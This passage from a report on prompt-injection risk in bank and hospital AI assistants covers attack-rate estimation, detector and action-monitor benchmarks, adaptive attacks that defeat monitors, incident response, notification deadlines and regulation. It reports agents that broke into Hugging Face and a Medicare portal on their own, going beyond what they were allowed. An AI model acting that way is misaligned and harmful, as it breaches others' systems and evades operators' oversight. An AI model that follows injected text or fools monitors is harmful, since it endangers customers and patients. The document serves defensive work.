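Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance, made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of them, and compared the forecasts with the true maximum among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when 900 queries were used to forecast the maximum among 90,000. They were too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

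One forecast in three was an underestimate, which is the dangerous error for an approver. The average error across all settings was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were very far off. Most of these forecasts were for the probability of one exact sentence. In a smaller trial that counted any answer containing a key term, the method correctly predicted in 75 percent of cases whether the most dangerous query would work more than half the time.

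The forecasts assume that the same process produces the test queries and later queries, and that attackers do not adapt. A bank could generate 900 planted texts with an attack program, run each several hundred times, and forecast how well the best of 90,000 texts from that program would work. The forecast would not cover a criminal who saw the first hundred refusals and tried something else. The method also needs at least ten texts that work occasionally, because a text with no successes has no score. When Jones and colleagues found too few, they raised the number of answers per query from 100 to 500.

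### Measuring events too rare to sample

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) note in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* that reliably estimating a probability of one in 100,000 by direct sampling may take about a million samples. Their method instead pauses the model partway through its answers, copies the partial answers that look most likely to go wrong, and drops some of the others. It divides the statistical weight among the copies so that the final estimate is still correct on average.

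Angell and colleagues instead alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers common. They sample from this unsafe version and weight each answer by how much more or less likely the original model was to give it than the unsafe version was. Five hundred samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, and overall the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling.

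*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, July 2026) tested such shortcuts on a problem with known answers, estimating how often a random input makes a tiny model, with one to four layers, choose a particular next token. Earlier researchers had measured the true probabilities with about 4.3 billion runs, and they ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Even that many runs produce only about four occurrences of a one-in-a-billion event, so the standard error is almost half the estimate.

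Two existing methods estimate the probability of a rare event by searching for inputs that trigger it. For the rarest events, they often found none and gave an estimate of zero. A third method, which recombines pieces of the model's internal activity, avoided estimates of zero but tended to overestimate the probability.

Parulekar and Liu's own method splits a rare event into less rare stages. If one sample in ten passes each of five stages, the event has a probability of 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, but no stage requires sampling anything rarer than one in ten. The estimates were less biased, but their errors varied more from one event to another. The best method depended on how heavily the scoring penalised underestimates. A hospital worried about missing a danger might prefer the one that tends to overestimate.

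Parulekar and Liu call their method a way to estimate risk empirically, "not a formal safety-certification method". All three approaches, as tested, also need access to the model's internals, which a bank doesn't have if it rents the model through a vendor's interface. An auditor who receives an estimate of zero from any such tool should ask whether the tool could have found the event.

### An older argument about aircraft

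Engineers had this debate about flight-control software more than 30 years ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a requirement that software fail with a probability of no more than one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. Such software would run for an average of ten billion hours before failing, so testing one copy until it failed would take over a million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

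Finding and fixing faults doesn't avoid the problem, because the common faults appear first and the remaining ones take longer and longer to find. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures for a command-and-control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

Testing can support the failure rate claimed for a bank's assistant more easily than the one claimed for an aircraft, because "below 0.1 percent" is a far less demanding claim and a program can run attacks quickly. Butler and Finelli accept that testing can establish very low failure rates for a system that receives inputs slowly in use but that testers can exercise fast. Broadwater's costs come to about $0.95 for 11,250 answers, including grading. At that price, three million answers would cost around $250, although testing a full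 agent with tools would cost much more.

So a bank may well be able to run enough attempts, but it is much harder to come up with enough different and clever ones and to check the results correctly. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe the same shift in ordinary software. Faster computers had made very long tests feasible, so a more important source of doubt was whether the test equipment and the program that judges the results could be trusted.

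### Adding evidence from the design

Critics of the pessimistic view say that engineers can sometimes justify a numerical estimate of software reliability. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that this is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Littlewood and Strigini also deny setting a universal limit on the reliability that engineers can claim. They think the limit depends on the system, the evidence available about it and what engineers know about similar systems. Combining test results with evidence about the design supports stronger claims than testing alone, but they found that for the most demanding systems the combined evidence still fell short of what was required, often by several orders of magnitude.

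Their "probability of perfection" is the probability that a particular fault is absent altogether. Careful design, code review and mathematical proof are evidence of this, but they give little information about how often the fault would appear if it were present. Testing mainly gives information about that frequency, and a bank can combine the two kinds of evidence.

Take the payment service that accepts only saved payees. Suppose that after a code review the bank puts the chance of a way round this rule at 10 percent, and that any such flaw would let 0.1 percent of the testers' attempts through. If the flaw exists, 3,000 attempts miss it with a probability of 5 percent. After a clean test, the chance that it exists is

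(0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90) ≈ 0.6 percent.

The bank now has much better evidence than either the review or the test provided alone. But if the flaw would let through only one attempt in a million, the same test leaves the probability that it exists at almost exactly 10 percent. Criminals don't choose their attempts at random, so one who understands the payment service might find that flaw on the first day. The bank has to rely on the review to protect against rare flaws of this kind.

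The starting figure of 10 percent is a judgement, and people make such judgements badly. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) writes that expensive analyses claiming accidents are very improbable are "so often wrong". Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting data on how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false. A bank should at least repeat the calculation with a higher starting figure. At 30 percent, the chance of a flaw after the clean test is about 2 percent.

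This reasoning works for the payment service, because a short piece of ordinary code could be free of the fault, but not for the language model. A strong claim about the whole application therefore has to rest mainly on the controls outside the model.

### A test report, rewritten

Suppose three outside testers attack the bank's rebuilt assistant and their firm's draft report concludes:

> The assistant withstood all 3,000 attacks. With 95% confidence it is 99.9% secure, so the remaining risk is negligible.

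The testers wrote 300 texts and ran each one ten times, so the 3,000 attempts were not independent. They tried only to make the assistant pay a stranger, but "secure" could refer to any kind of failure. The draft also leaves out six attempts in which the model ordered the payment and the payment service refused it. A 0.1 percent success rate would not be negligible to a bank that attackers can target thousands of times.

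A version the firm could defend would read:

> Over two weeks in November 2026, three testers with the design documents and ordinary customer accounts tried to make version 4.2 of the assistant pay someone the customer had not saved as a payee. They wrote 300 texts, placed them in transfer descriptions and ran each ten times. No payment left the bank. If the 300 texts are a fair sample of what these testers would write, then with 95% confidence fewer than 1% of such texts would cause a payment within ten runs. Two texts made the model order a payment, which the payment service rejected, so the corresponding limit for the model without the payment service is 2.1%. The main reason to expect no payments to strangers is that the payment service accepts only saved payees, and a separate code review found no way round this rule. The test does not give the probability that a criminal will succeed,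 because a criminal may have more time or use methods the testers did not try. The testers did not examine false warnings, leaks of customer data or uploaded files. The results apply only to version 4.2 with its current model, prompt, tools, permissions and filters.

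## Monitoring live systems and responding to a failure

The bank's test report covers one version of its assistant and the attacks that three testers thought of. After launch, strangers will try other attacks. Monitoring should alert the bank to a successful attack soon enough to limit the harm, and keep a record that investigators can use to work out what happened.

### What to record

An ordinary server log might show that the assistant read 30 transactions and then called the payment service, but not which of the 30 descriptions contained instructions. The bank then couldn't look for other customers who had received the same text. A more useful log links the following entries under one session number.

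| Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Each piece of text in the model's input, with its source | Which text took control, and who else received it? |
| Each tool call, with its details and result | What did the model try to do? |
| Each customer's or patient's record opened | Whose data did it reach? |
| Each approval, with what the screen displayed | Could the person have noticed the problem? |
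| Each outgoing message and web request, with the other server's reply | Did anything leave? |
| Versions of the model, prompt, tools and filters | Do the test results still apply? |

The software around the model should write these log entries, because a hijacked model may misreport its own actions. The log should include calls that a control refused, since each may mean that injected text influenced the model.

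Such a log is also a second copy of the institution's most sensitive data. A year of logs from a chart assistant could contain summaries of most of the hospital's patients, and a thief could steal them without hijacking the assistant. If the record system keeps old versions of charts, the hospital can reduce this risk by storing a pointer to the version the assistant read and saving full copies only of outside text and the model's output. It can also restrict who reads the log and delete the full text sooner than the rest of the log. But if the hospital deletes the text after 30 days and discovers an attack after 60, it may have to treat every patient whose chart the assistant opened as affected.

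### Monitoring the text

An injection detector is a classifier that reads incoming text and scores how likely it is to contain an attack. The operator chooses the score that triggers an alarm. Lowering this threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text, so a catch rate means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless texts flagged.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared fifteen detectors on three public benchmarks. AgentDojo and τ-bench supply the kind of data that an agent's tools return, while BIPIA consists of emails, tables and code. The table shows the share of attacks that four of the detectors caught at a 1 percent false-alarm rate.

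| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

PIGuard's developers had trained it on BIPIA material, which explains its success on BIPIA. It gave the maximum score of 1.00 to a banking tool's harmless message that a password had been updated. False-alarm rates varied much less than catch rates between the two agent benchmarks. A bank can easily measure false-alarm rates by running a detector on its own assistant's data. Liu used only fixed attacks and regards the catch rates as upper bounds.

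A detector can also score well on a test by using a shortcut. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) reports that simple statistics about a conversation, mainly how far it had progressed, achieved an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98 in a standard test. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case, so guessing scores 0.5.

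A larger model used as the detector still raises false alarms. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested general-purpose models on pairs of web pages that were identical except for an injection. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score of these models but flagged 14 to 15 percent of the clean pages. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 4 to 5 percent but missed more attacks. A small detector that the team trained on similar pairs did better overall, with false-alarm rates of 1 to 7 percent depending on the page format.

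### Monitoring the actions

An action monitor looks for unusual behaviour, such as a payment to an account the customer has never paid, dozens of customers suddenly paying the same stranger, or an assistant opening 40 charts while the clinician has one on screen. Ordinary code can check for all of these. The payment checks do not depend on how the attacker words an instruction, because the stolen money still has to go to an account.

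A language model can also judge actions. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested models as monitors on simulated transcripts of agents at work. A monitor that looked for harmful intent anywhere in the conversation had an AUC of 0.52 on prompt injections, barely better than guessing. A monitor instructed to judge only the agent's current action had an AUC of 0.985 on the same transcripts.

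The text monitor did so badly partly because every transcript in this part of the benchmark contained an injection, and the test counted a transcript as harmless if the agent had ignored it. A monitor that reacts to hostile text can't distinguish ignored injections from successful attacks, but the bank needs to, because only a successful attack requires it to recover money or warn customers.

The action monitor caught 99.7 percent of the successful injections with false alarms limited to 10 percent. With the threshold chosen for timing, its first alarm came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the attack in 95 percent of cases, early enough for software to block the last step. These figures don't measure how often the monitor would flag ordinary traffic without injections. A separate test in the benchmark, on harmful requests that users had split into innocent-looking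 steps, did include ordinary harmless transcripts, and the same monitor caught 94 percent of the harmful cases there with the same false-alarm limit. A single language model wrote the agents' behaviour in all the transcripts, and good results on the benchmark don't show how well a monitor would work against an attacker trying to evade it.

Monitoring actions doesn't help when the harm is in the answer itself. The assistant can show a false warning or leave out an allergy without making any unusual tool calls. The hospital needs a separate check for these errors, such as code that compares the allergies in each summary with those in the chart.

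### When the attacker adapts

Chen and colleagues also tested an agent built on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite against an attack program that revised its text after each failure. They ran the test with and without their detector screening each page.

| | Without detector | With detector |
|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeds on the first attempt | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Attack succeeds within 8 attempts | 78.9% | 60.4% |
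| Attack succeeds within 64 attempts | 93.6% | 84.2% |
| Agent completes its task when there is no attack | 97.9% | 91.2% |

The detector had blocked 95 percent of the pages with the original attacks. Against the adaptive attacker, it mostly delayed a successful attack, raising the average number of attempts needed from about 10 to 17. The delay helps only if someone responds before the attack succeeds. A bank that suspends a sender after three flagged transfers won't allow that account 64 attempts, although a determined criminal may have more accounts.

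In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) attacked agents with pop-ups that looked like ordinary login or security notices. Their adaptive attacks succeeded about 92 percent of the time, averaged over the defences they tested. The agents ran on a small model, so agents running on stronger models might resist better.

One of those defences, DeAction, is an action monitor in which a language model compares each proposed click with the user's task. The attacks still succeeded 74 percent of the time against one type of agent and 88 percent against the other. DeAction also raised false alarms in 43 of 60 harmless runs with the first type and 5 of 60 with the second. Its check relies partly on a screenshot, which contains the attacker's pop-up. A rule that compares a payee's account number with a saved list doesn't use the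 pop-up as input, so the pop-up's wording can't change the result.

Zhang and colleagues then retrained another of the defences on their attack pages. The retrained detector, which examines a page's screenshot and code, stopped all the original attacks, but its false-alarm rate on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1 percent to 38.9 percent for one type of agent and 76.7 percent for the other.

### Ten attacks in a million interactions

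Even a very good detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a bank's assistant handles a million interactions in a month, ten of which contain an attack. A detector that catches 99 percent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless interactions would raise

0.99 × 10 ≈ 10 true alarms

0.01 × 999,990 ≈ 10,000 false alarms.

Only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. Checking them all at five minutes each takes more than 830 hours, roughly what five full-time analysts work in a month. GPT-6 Astra's false-alarm rate would produce about 140,000 false alarms.

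Data from live websites show the same pattern. Chen and colleagues started with about 1.09 million distinct pages that a deployed browser agent had read. Either the agent's detector had flagged each page or a keyword search had matched it. Three language models then voted on each page, and only 5.3 percent of the pages contained a real injection.

A second automatic check can make the analysts' work manageable. The first detector passes suspicious interactions to this check without blocking them, so a false alarm only leads to one more automatic check. The bank could then alert an analyst only if the assistant also did something unusual. If the second check catches 90 percent of the attacks passed to it and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless interactions, the analysts receive about 109 alerts, nine of them for real attacks.

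The bank could instead use the text detector alone and send an alert only when a flagged interaction includes a payment, a change to a record or an outgoing message. If 2 percent of interactions include one of these, false alarms fall from 10,000 to about 200.

| Arrangement | False alarms | Real attacks caught | Analysts' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every flagged text | 10,000 | 10 | 834 hours |
| Flagged text followed by an unusual action | 100 | 9 | 9 hours |
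| Flagged text in a high-consequence interaction | 200 | 10 at most | 17 hours |

The second row assumes that the two checks make mistakes independently, which won't be quite true. For example, when a new landlord sends a customer bank details, the message looks suspicious as text, and the customer's first payment to that landlord looks suspicious as an action. In the third row, an attack that only displays a false warning raises no alert.

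A bank shouldn't turn on alerts that nobody has time to read, because a court may count the ignored warnings against it, as happened in the Patco case.

### Why a quiet log is weak evidence

Detectors usually rate the attacks they miss as clearly safe, so an analyst who reviewed only borderline cases would find almost none of them. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, set three detectors to a 1 percent false-alarm rate on one dataset and then tested them on other kinds of attack. The share they missed ranged from 1 to 97 percent. In every case with enough misses to measure, the detectors had on average rated the missed attacks at least 99 percent likely to be safe.

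Users may not notice a successful attack either. In Chen and colleagues' test with the detector in place, 194 attacks changed something in the application, and in 182 of these the agent also completed the user's real task.

Reading a random sample of unflagged interactions is unlikely to uncover missed attacks. If there are ten attacks in a million interactions, a reviewer who reads 300 has a 0.3 percent chance of seeing one. Reviewing every first payment to a new payee is a better use of the same time.

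The institution can also test its alarms by planting harmless injections in accounts it controls. If 60 different texts all trigger an alert, the institution can use the rule of three to claim, with 95 percent confidence, that its monitoring misses fewer than 5 percent of similar texts. The test also shows whether alerts reach the person on duty.

Even a company with exceptional expertise can miss what its own agent is doing. According to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, an OpenAI agent broke into the technology firm Hugging Face in 2026, and OpenAI didn't notice until well after others had contained the attack and alerted the FBI.

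### What to do after an attack succeeds

The institution should decide the order of its response before a failure occurs. In the earlier example of 50,000 hostile transfers, the steps would be as follows.

1. **Suspend the tool or the agent.** The duty analyst needs a switch outside the model and permission to use it at three in the morning. Turning off payments alone may not be enough, because the assistant could still display false warnings. A hospital needs a manual way to do the assistant's work in the meantime.
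2. **Revoke credentials.** Suspending an agent does nothing about a password or key that the attacker has already copied, as could have happened with the AI scribe. The institution should end open sessions and replace every credential the agent could reach.
3. **Preserve the logs.** Staff should stop automatic deletion and copy the planted text, the agent's saved memory and the software settings before anyone repairs anything.
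4. **Find everyone exposed to the same text.** The bank should search for exact copies, then for reworded versions, the same senders and the same destination accounts. It needs separate counts of customers who received the text (50,000), those whose assistant read it (10,000) and those it harmed. It must also keep the text away from the assistant, or the attack will work again after the restart.
5. **Reverse the payments.** The bank asks the receiving banks to freeze and return the money. A hospital restores altered records and contacts clinicians who relied on a false summary.
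6. **Notify** regulators, customers or patients, vendors and insurers.
7. **Retest.** Testers check the repair against the saved attack before the assistant goes back into service. The bank can restore reading first and payments last.

This order suits a small team that can do only one thing at a time. A larger institution should start recalling fraudulent payments as soon as it identifies the first one, because thieves move money quickly. Someone should immediately phone a doctor who is about to prescribe from a falsified summary.

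### Notification deadlines

The legal deadlines may start running while the institution is still on the first step. The 36-hour limit for US banks is in 12 CFR 53.3 (2023). The limits under DORA, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act for financial companies, are in Article 5 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025). The others are in 45 CFR 164.404 to 164.408 for HIPAA, Articles 33 and 34 of the GDPR, and 23 NYCRR 500.17 for New York's Department of Financial Services.

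| Rule | Whom to notify | Time limit | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bank rule | Main federal regulator | 36 hours | The bank determines that a notifiable incident has occurred |
| HIPAA | Patients, HHS and, for more than 500 residents of one state, the media | 60 days at most; for breaches affecting fewer than 500 people, HHS can wait until 60 days after the end of the year | The provider knows of the breach, or would have known with reasonable diligence |
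| GDPR | Data protection regulator; also the people affected if the risk to them is high | Regulator within 72 hours where feasible; people without undue delay | The organisation becomes aware of the breach |
| DORA, first notice | Financial regulator | 4 hours after classifying the incident as major, and 24 hours after becoming aware of it | Classification and awareness |
| DORA, later reports | Financial regulator | Intermediate report within 72 hours; final report within a month | The first notice, then the latest intermediate report |
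| New York | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours for an extortion payment | The company determines that an incident has occurred, or makes the payment |

Most of these rules have a threshold. The American bank rule covers only incidents that seriously disrupt a bank's services or operations, or are reasonably likely to, so a theft from a few customers would probably not count. HIPAA requires notices only when an incident meets the breach test described earlier. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR deadline to 96 hours and applying it only to high-risk breaches, so a hospital should check the current text when it writes its plan.

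An EU bank might have several reporting deadlines at once. If it becomes aware of an attack at 9:00 on Monday and classifies it as major at 15:00, its first DORA notice is due by 19:00 that day. If the attack also exposed customers' data, the GDPR notice is due by 9:00 on Thursday.

The FDIC's *Computer-Security Incident Notification* (2021) requires a bank's service provider to tell the bank as soon as possible about an incident that materially disrupts, or is likely to materially disrupt, covered services for four hours or more. A hijacked assistant can leak data without any disruption, so the bank's contract should also require notice of such leaks.

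### Late notice in the Medicare portal case

A breach of an Australian government website in 2026 shows how long notification can take when no fixed procedure exists. OpenAI had assigned an internal agent to research medical spending, and the agent broke into a Medicare statistics portal on its own, not because of a prompt injection. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence of events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament.

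| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident after a review of past agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible, keeps for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
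| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability |

OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient-level records or personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese still complained that OpenAI took "way too long" to reveal the breach, as Kobie (2026) reported in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*.

The email came 83 days after the intrusion. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI recorded the incident, and at least 29 passed afterward. Better monitoring could have shortened the first period, and a contractual deadline for notice would address the second, at least between an institution and its own vendors. The agency then lost another day and a half because the warning went to a shared inbox. An institution can avoid that delay by giving each vendor a phone number that someone answers at night and asking the vendor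 to test it once a year.

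## What regulators and published standards ask for

Regulators set deadlines for reporting incidents to the hour, but they are much vaguer about what a bank or hospital must show before it puts an assistant into service. Some of the applicable documents are law, some are guidance that a regulator can't enforce directly, and some are voluntary standards that a customer or insurer may write into a contract. None of them appears to set a maximum attack success rate or a number of attempts that an application must withstand, so they are more useful as lists of controls to check and tests to run.

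### The gap in American guidance on models

For 15 years, American banks decided whether to trust a model, such as one that predicts loan defaults, by following guidance usually known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. It called for banks to validate models before use, monitor them afterwards, and subject them to "effective challenge" from people with the competence and influence to object. On 17 April 2026 the three federal bank regulators replaced it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the new guidance as Bulletin 2026-13, and the Federal Reserve issued it as SR 26-2.

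The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI because such models are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance covers complex methods that use statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates, and it excludes ordinary rule-based software. In a bank's assistant, an injection filter that scores each text, and is not itself a generative model, probably falls within the guidance. The language model behind the filter doesn't, and neither does the rule that payments can go only to saved payees. A bank that validated only what the guidance covers would examine the filter but not the payee rule, which is the most important control.

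For the models it does cover, the guidance is shorter and looser than SR 11-7. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that a validator still checks whether a model's method is sound, its results match what happened and it keeps working. But the regulators now put more weight on the rigor of the review than on whether the reviewers work in a separate department. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets, whereas the old threshold was $1 billion.

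A bank that ignores the guidance will not face supervisory criticism for that alone. Orrick notes that a footnote still lets regulators act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor model risk management. For generative and agentic AI, Orrick says banks should rely on their broader risk management.

An American Banker opinion piece on the new guidance argues that the OCC was right to remove a framework that suited language models poorly, and that the danger lies in not replacing it. It predicts that examiners will keep asking how a bank tests and monitors its generative AI and who challenges the results. It also notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had concluded that SR 11-7 was legally a rule, although the regulators had called it guidance. A second American Banker opinion piece, *Regulatory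 silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, also argues that banks must still manage the risks of generative AI.

The loss of SR 11-7 for AI assistants is easy to exaggerate, because it dealt mainly with models that give wrong estimates, and comparing past estimates with results reveals little about an attacker who hasn't tried yet. But a bank's own validators could cite SR 11-7 when they refused to approve a system, and they no longer have a document to cite when that system is an AI assistant.

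Older federal information security standards fill part of the gap, and they are binding. Those for national banks are in appendix B to 12 CFR part 30. A bank must assess foreseeable threats to customer information and regularly test its key controls, and people independent of the security programme should conduct or review those tests. An assistant that can open customers' transactions clearly comes within these standards, but they don't specify how much testing is enough.

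The regulators also promised a formal request for information on banks' use of AI. It had not appeared by mid-June, according to DefenseStorm (2026), a security vendor. In May the OCC's half-yearly risk report warned that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of attacks on banks. The law firm Goodwin took this as a sign that guidance was coming (*OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon*, 2026).

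### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November the OCC published Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026). Following an executive order, the OCC uses "super intelligence" for everything that federal law previously called artificial intelligence, together with the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The term therefore covers an ordinary chatbot that summarises spending. The title could mislead a bank's compliance staff, because "super intelligence" usually means a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human. A bank that searches new rules only for "AI" could also miss the ones that use the new term.

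The framework sets out what the OCC's examiners should consider when they review a bank's use of AI, and it applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance left out. It groups 16 components into six pillars. The examples in the last column apply them to a bank's payment assistant.

| Pillar | What the examiner considers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which actions the system may take | The assistant may pay only saved payees |
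| Risk | The consequences if an output or action is wrong | A payment to a thief may be impossible to recover |
| Control | Safeguards against unauthorised or unsafe actions | The payment service checks every payee |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable | A named executive receives reports of refused payments |
| Resilience | Whether the bank can detect, contain and recover from a failure | The duty analyst can switch the assistant off |
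| Assurance | Evidence that the controls still work | Testers have attacked the current version |

An examiner can place each use of AI in a risk tier, a group of uses whose failures would be about equally serious. The OCC says the tier may depend on the possible consequences, how much the bank lets the system act on its own and how closely people oversee it, rather than how advanced the technology is. By this reasoning, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Uses in a higher tier may need less autonomy, more direct human oversight and more independent validation.

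Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's guide to the components, lists further factors, including reversibility, the sensitivity of the data and the scope of the system's permissions. The list matters for a read-only assistant like bunq's, because a bank that looked only at autonomy would put it in a low tier. The customer impact factor should raise its tier, but only if the person filling in the form has considered false warnings.

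Several components fit prompt injection well, although they are general. An examiner may treat the breadth of an agent's permissions and tool access as part of its attack surface, which is close to the idea of reach. The framework distinguishes a person who approves an action before it happens from one who watches and can step in. The second person must have what Morrison Foerster calls a "practical ability to intervene", which an analyst who receives 10,000 alerts a month doesn't have. The resilience component also covers outside agents that enter through the bank's own channels, including the customers' agents that banks have been trying to block.

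The framework comes closest to addressing rare failures in its component on performance monitoring, under which a bank may look at both average performance and low-frequency events that could cause material harm. This distinction is right, but monitoring may detect a successful attack only after it has cost someone money. Morrison Foerster reports that the range, rigour, frequency and independence of testing may depend on how material the use is. A bank has to decide for itself how many attack attempts that requires and who should run them.

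According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the framework sets no expectations for banks, and the OCC doesn't expect them to assess themselves against it. The OCC does still expect every activity to be safe, sound and lawful. Its regulations, which CustomsMobile reproduces, bar examiners from formally criticising a bank for not complying with guidance but let them cite guidance as an example of safe and sound conduct. So an examiner can't formally criticise a bank for having no risk tiers, but can still call it unsafe that nobody has considered what a hijacked payment assistant could do. The bank will find that conversation easier if it has answers to the framework's six pillars on file.

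The Treasury Department published a voluntary Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework in February 2026. Watson (2026), in *AI Is Becoming a Bank Risk-Control Problem, Not Just a Tech Experiment*, describes it as an adaptation of a general framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes technical standards. The Treasury framework turns broad principles such as accountability and resilience into 230 control objectives, which a bank can work through according to how far it has adopted AI. Completing the objectives is evidence that a bank has controls, but the bank needs separate tests to learn how often an attacker gets past them. Watson also mentions voluntary principles that six banks have published for AI agents that make purchases.

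### Banks in Europe, Britain and Singapore

DORA, the EU law behind some of the incident deadlines, binds banks directly. Each year, a bank must test every system that supports a critical or important function. Article 25 lists suitable methods, including source code reviews and penetration tests, in which testers try to break in. Supervisors also select certain institutions that must undergo threat-led penetration testing at least once every three years. Specialists first study which criminals are likely to attack the bank and how. A red team then imitates those criminals, attacking the live systems for at least 12 weeks without most of the bank's staff knowing.

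Such a test would treat a planted payment reference as another possible entry point. DORA doesn't require the testers to try one, however, so they will probably do so only if the bank's assistant supports a function in the test's scope and the threat specialists think of it. The red team looks for one route to a chosen target and stops looking for others once it reaches that target, so the test can show that a serious attack is possible but can't provide an attack success rate. Three years is also a long interval between tests for an assistant whose underlying model may change several times a year.

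Britain has kept model-risk guidance of the kind that American regulators dropped for AI. The Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23, in effect since May 2024, sets principles for banks that use their own models to calculate capital. It defines models broadly and does not exclude generative AI. The principles include independent validation but do not specifically address injected text. The Bank of England also runs CBEST, a threat-led testing scheme similar to DORA's. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which protects consumers, has preferred to apply its existing rules to AI. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised British regulators for waiting to see what happened, and asked the FCA for practical guidance by the end of the year.

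The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025 that expressly include generative AI and agents. Under the proposal, a bank would list its uses of AI, rate each by impact, complexity and how heavily the bank relies on it, and match its testing and oversight to the rating. Banks would have 12 months to adjust once the authority issued a final version. A Singapore bank can't be fined merely for departing from guidelines, but the authority may consider the departure when it judges how risky the bank is. The guidelines therefore carry more weight than the OCC gives its own framework.

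### Medical devices and everything else in a hospital

American law is strictest about software that counts as a medical device. If a device can connect to the internet, Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires its maker to show reasonable assurance that the device is secure before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears it. The maker must also plan how to find and fix weaknesses after the sale. In guidance reissued in June 2025, the FDA asks applicants for a model of likely threats and for penetration test reports that state who the testers were, how independent they were, how long they worked and what they found. The guidance isn't binding, but the FDA may refuse an application that ignores it.

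The FDA advises device makers to assess a cybersecurity weakness by its exploitability, meaning how easily an attacker could use it, and by the harm that could follow. Its reasoning is that nobody can estimate the likelihood of an incident from historical data or modelling, as engineers do for the failure of a part. This approach suits prompt injection, where past rates are a poor guide to next year's. It also means that a maker can't dismiss a dangerous weakness just because nobody has exploited it yet.

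These rules apply only to software that meets the definition of a device. A scribe that only drafts notes usually doesn't. Since 2016, federal law has also excluded some software that advises clinicians, if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations and other conditions are met. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance so that more of this software goes without review. The exclusion relies on clinicians noticing bad recommendations, but they may not notice if injected text has changed the stated basis as well as the recommendation.

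For a chart assistant outside the FDA's rules, HIPAA's Security Rule remains the main binding security requirement. Hospitals can also use two sets of voluntary guidance. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published guidance with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. It recommends local testing before use, continued monitoring and confidential reporting of AI safety events, but accreditation does not depend on following it. The reporting could be valuable, because a hospital that finds a prompt injection in a referral letter otherwise has few ways to warn others. In November 2025, the Health Sector Coordinating Council, in which companies and government agencies work together on security, announced a series of AI guides on subjects including incident response and outside suppliers.

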